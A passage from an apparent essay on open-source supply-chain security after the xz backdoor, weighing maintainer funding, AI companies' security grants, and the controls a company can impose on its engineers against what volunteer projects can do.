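Most of these defences require extra work, which at many open-source projects falls to volunteers. Tidelift, a company whose business is paying maintainers, cites a survey in which 60% of the maintainers were unpaid hobbyists. In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it untenable that the internet's security depends on obscure volunteers. The OpenSSF and OpenJS foundations have argued for more funding and support. An article from the Wilson Center, a US research institute,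 recommends that companies that build on open source contribute code, create award programmes or employ maintainers.

Michał Zalewski, a security researcher, questioned such easy fixes in essays he published soon after the discovery of the xz backdoor. He pointed out that many small libraries are essentially finished and offer too little work to keep anyone interested, with or without pay. He also argued that hobbyists cannot be the only defence critical infrastructure has against foreign intelligence services, and that catching spies is a job for intelligence agencies.

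Zalewski is right that a salary would not have taught Collin to recognise a false identity. Employees can be deceived too, and LiteLLM and Amazon were compromised even though they paid their engineers. But defenders can sometimes stop a spy without identifying him. A second person who routinely compared xz's archives with its repository could have found the unexplained files without suspecting Tan. Money can pay for that person's time. It would also have made Tan's offer of free help less attractive to Collin, who had said his resources were too limited.

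Hostile states can also finance open-source projects. A reader of Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* raised this objection to relying on wealthy backers for funding. Projects that accept money therefore still have to decide whom to trust with commit rights.

AI companies have started to fund open-source security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from a group that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. This is a small sum for the industry, enough to employ 100 people for a year at $125,000 each. Anthropic has also promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, partly for tools to examine packages uploaded to PyPI. A grant like that may protect more people than the same money divided among maintainers, because a registry's checks cover every package, including those whose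 maintainers don't want money or advice.

Funding can also help projects rely less on weak components. Participants in the government summit praised Alpha-Omega, a security programme at the Linux Foundation, for its work with Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing. After an audit of Airflow's dependencies, the project found or created alternatives to some of them. Russ Cox, who wrote the xz timeline, was less optimistic in a 2025 article in ACM Queue. He argues that the problems of software supply chains have barely changed in half a century because they are fundamental, and that there are no easy answers.

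### What a company can require of its staff

An AI company can impose controls on employees that a volunteer project cannot. It can verify their identities, supply their computers and decide what software runs on them. A managed laptop might have blocked the program that Saayman installed before his meeting. The company can also make every engineer use a physical security key, require packages to reach a minimum age before any of its machines install them, and keep detailed logs. If a rule requires two approvals, the company can pay a second reviewer to be available, including at night.

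A volunteer project can adopt some of the same rules through GitHub or a registry, but its maintainers work on their own computers in their spare time. The project has no authority to inspect those computers after an attack, and a maintainer who finds the rules tiresome can leave. A company can set a deadline for following its rules and check that everyone has met it, though it may be slow to apply them, as OpenAI was after the axios compromise.

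Companies can protect themselves from some weaknesses in volunteer projects without asking the maintainers for anything. They can keep approved copies of packages on their own servers, wait before adopting new versions, and build important packages themselves from the public source. SLSA notes that an independent builder with separate systems would not have inherited the problem in TanStack's pipeline.

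A company that employs a maintainer can extend some of its controls to the project. The maintainer gets a managed computer, paid time for reviews and an identity check. The drawback is that one of the project's users then pays the person who approves its code. PyTorch's rule that maintainers serve as individuals is one attempt to limit this influence.
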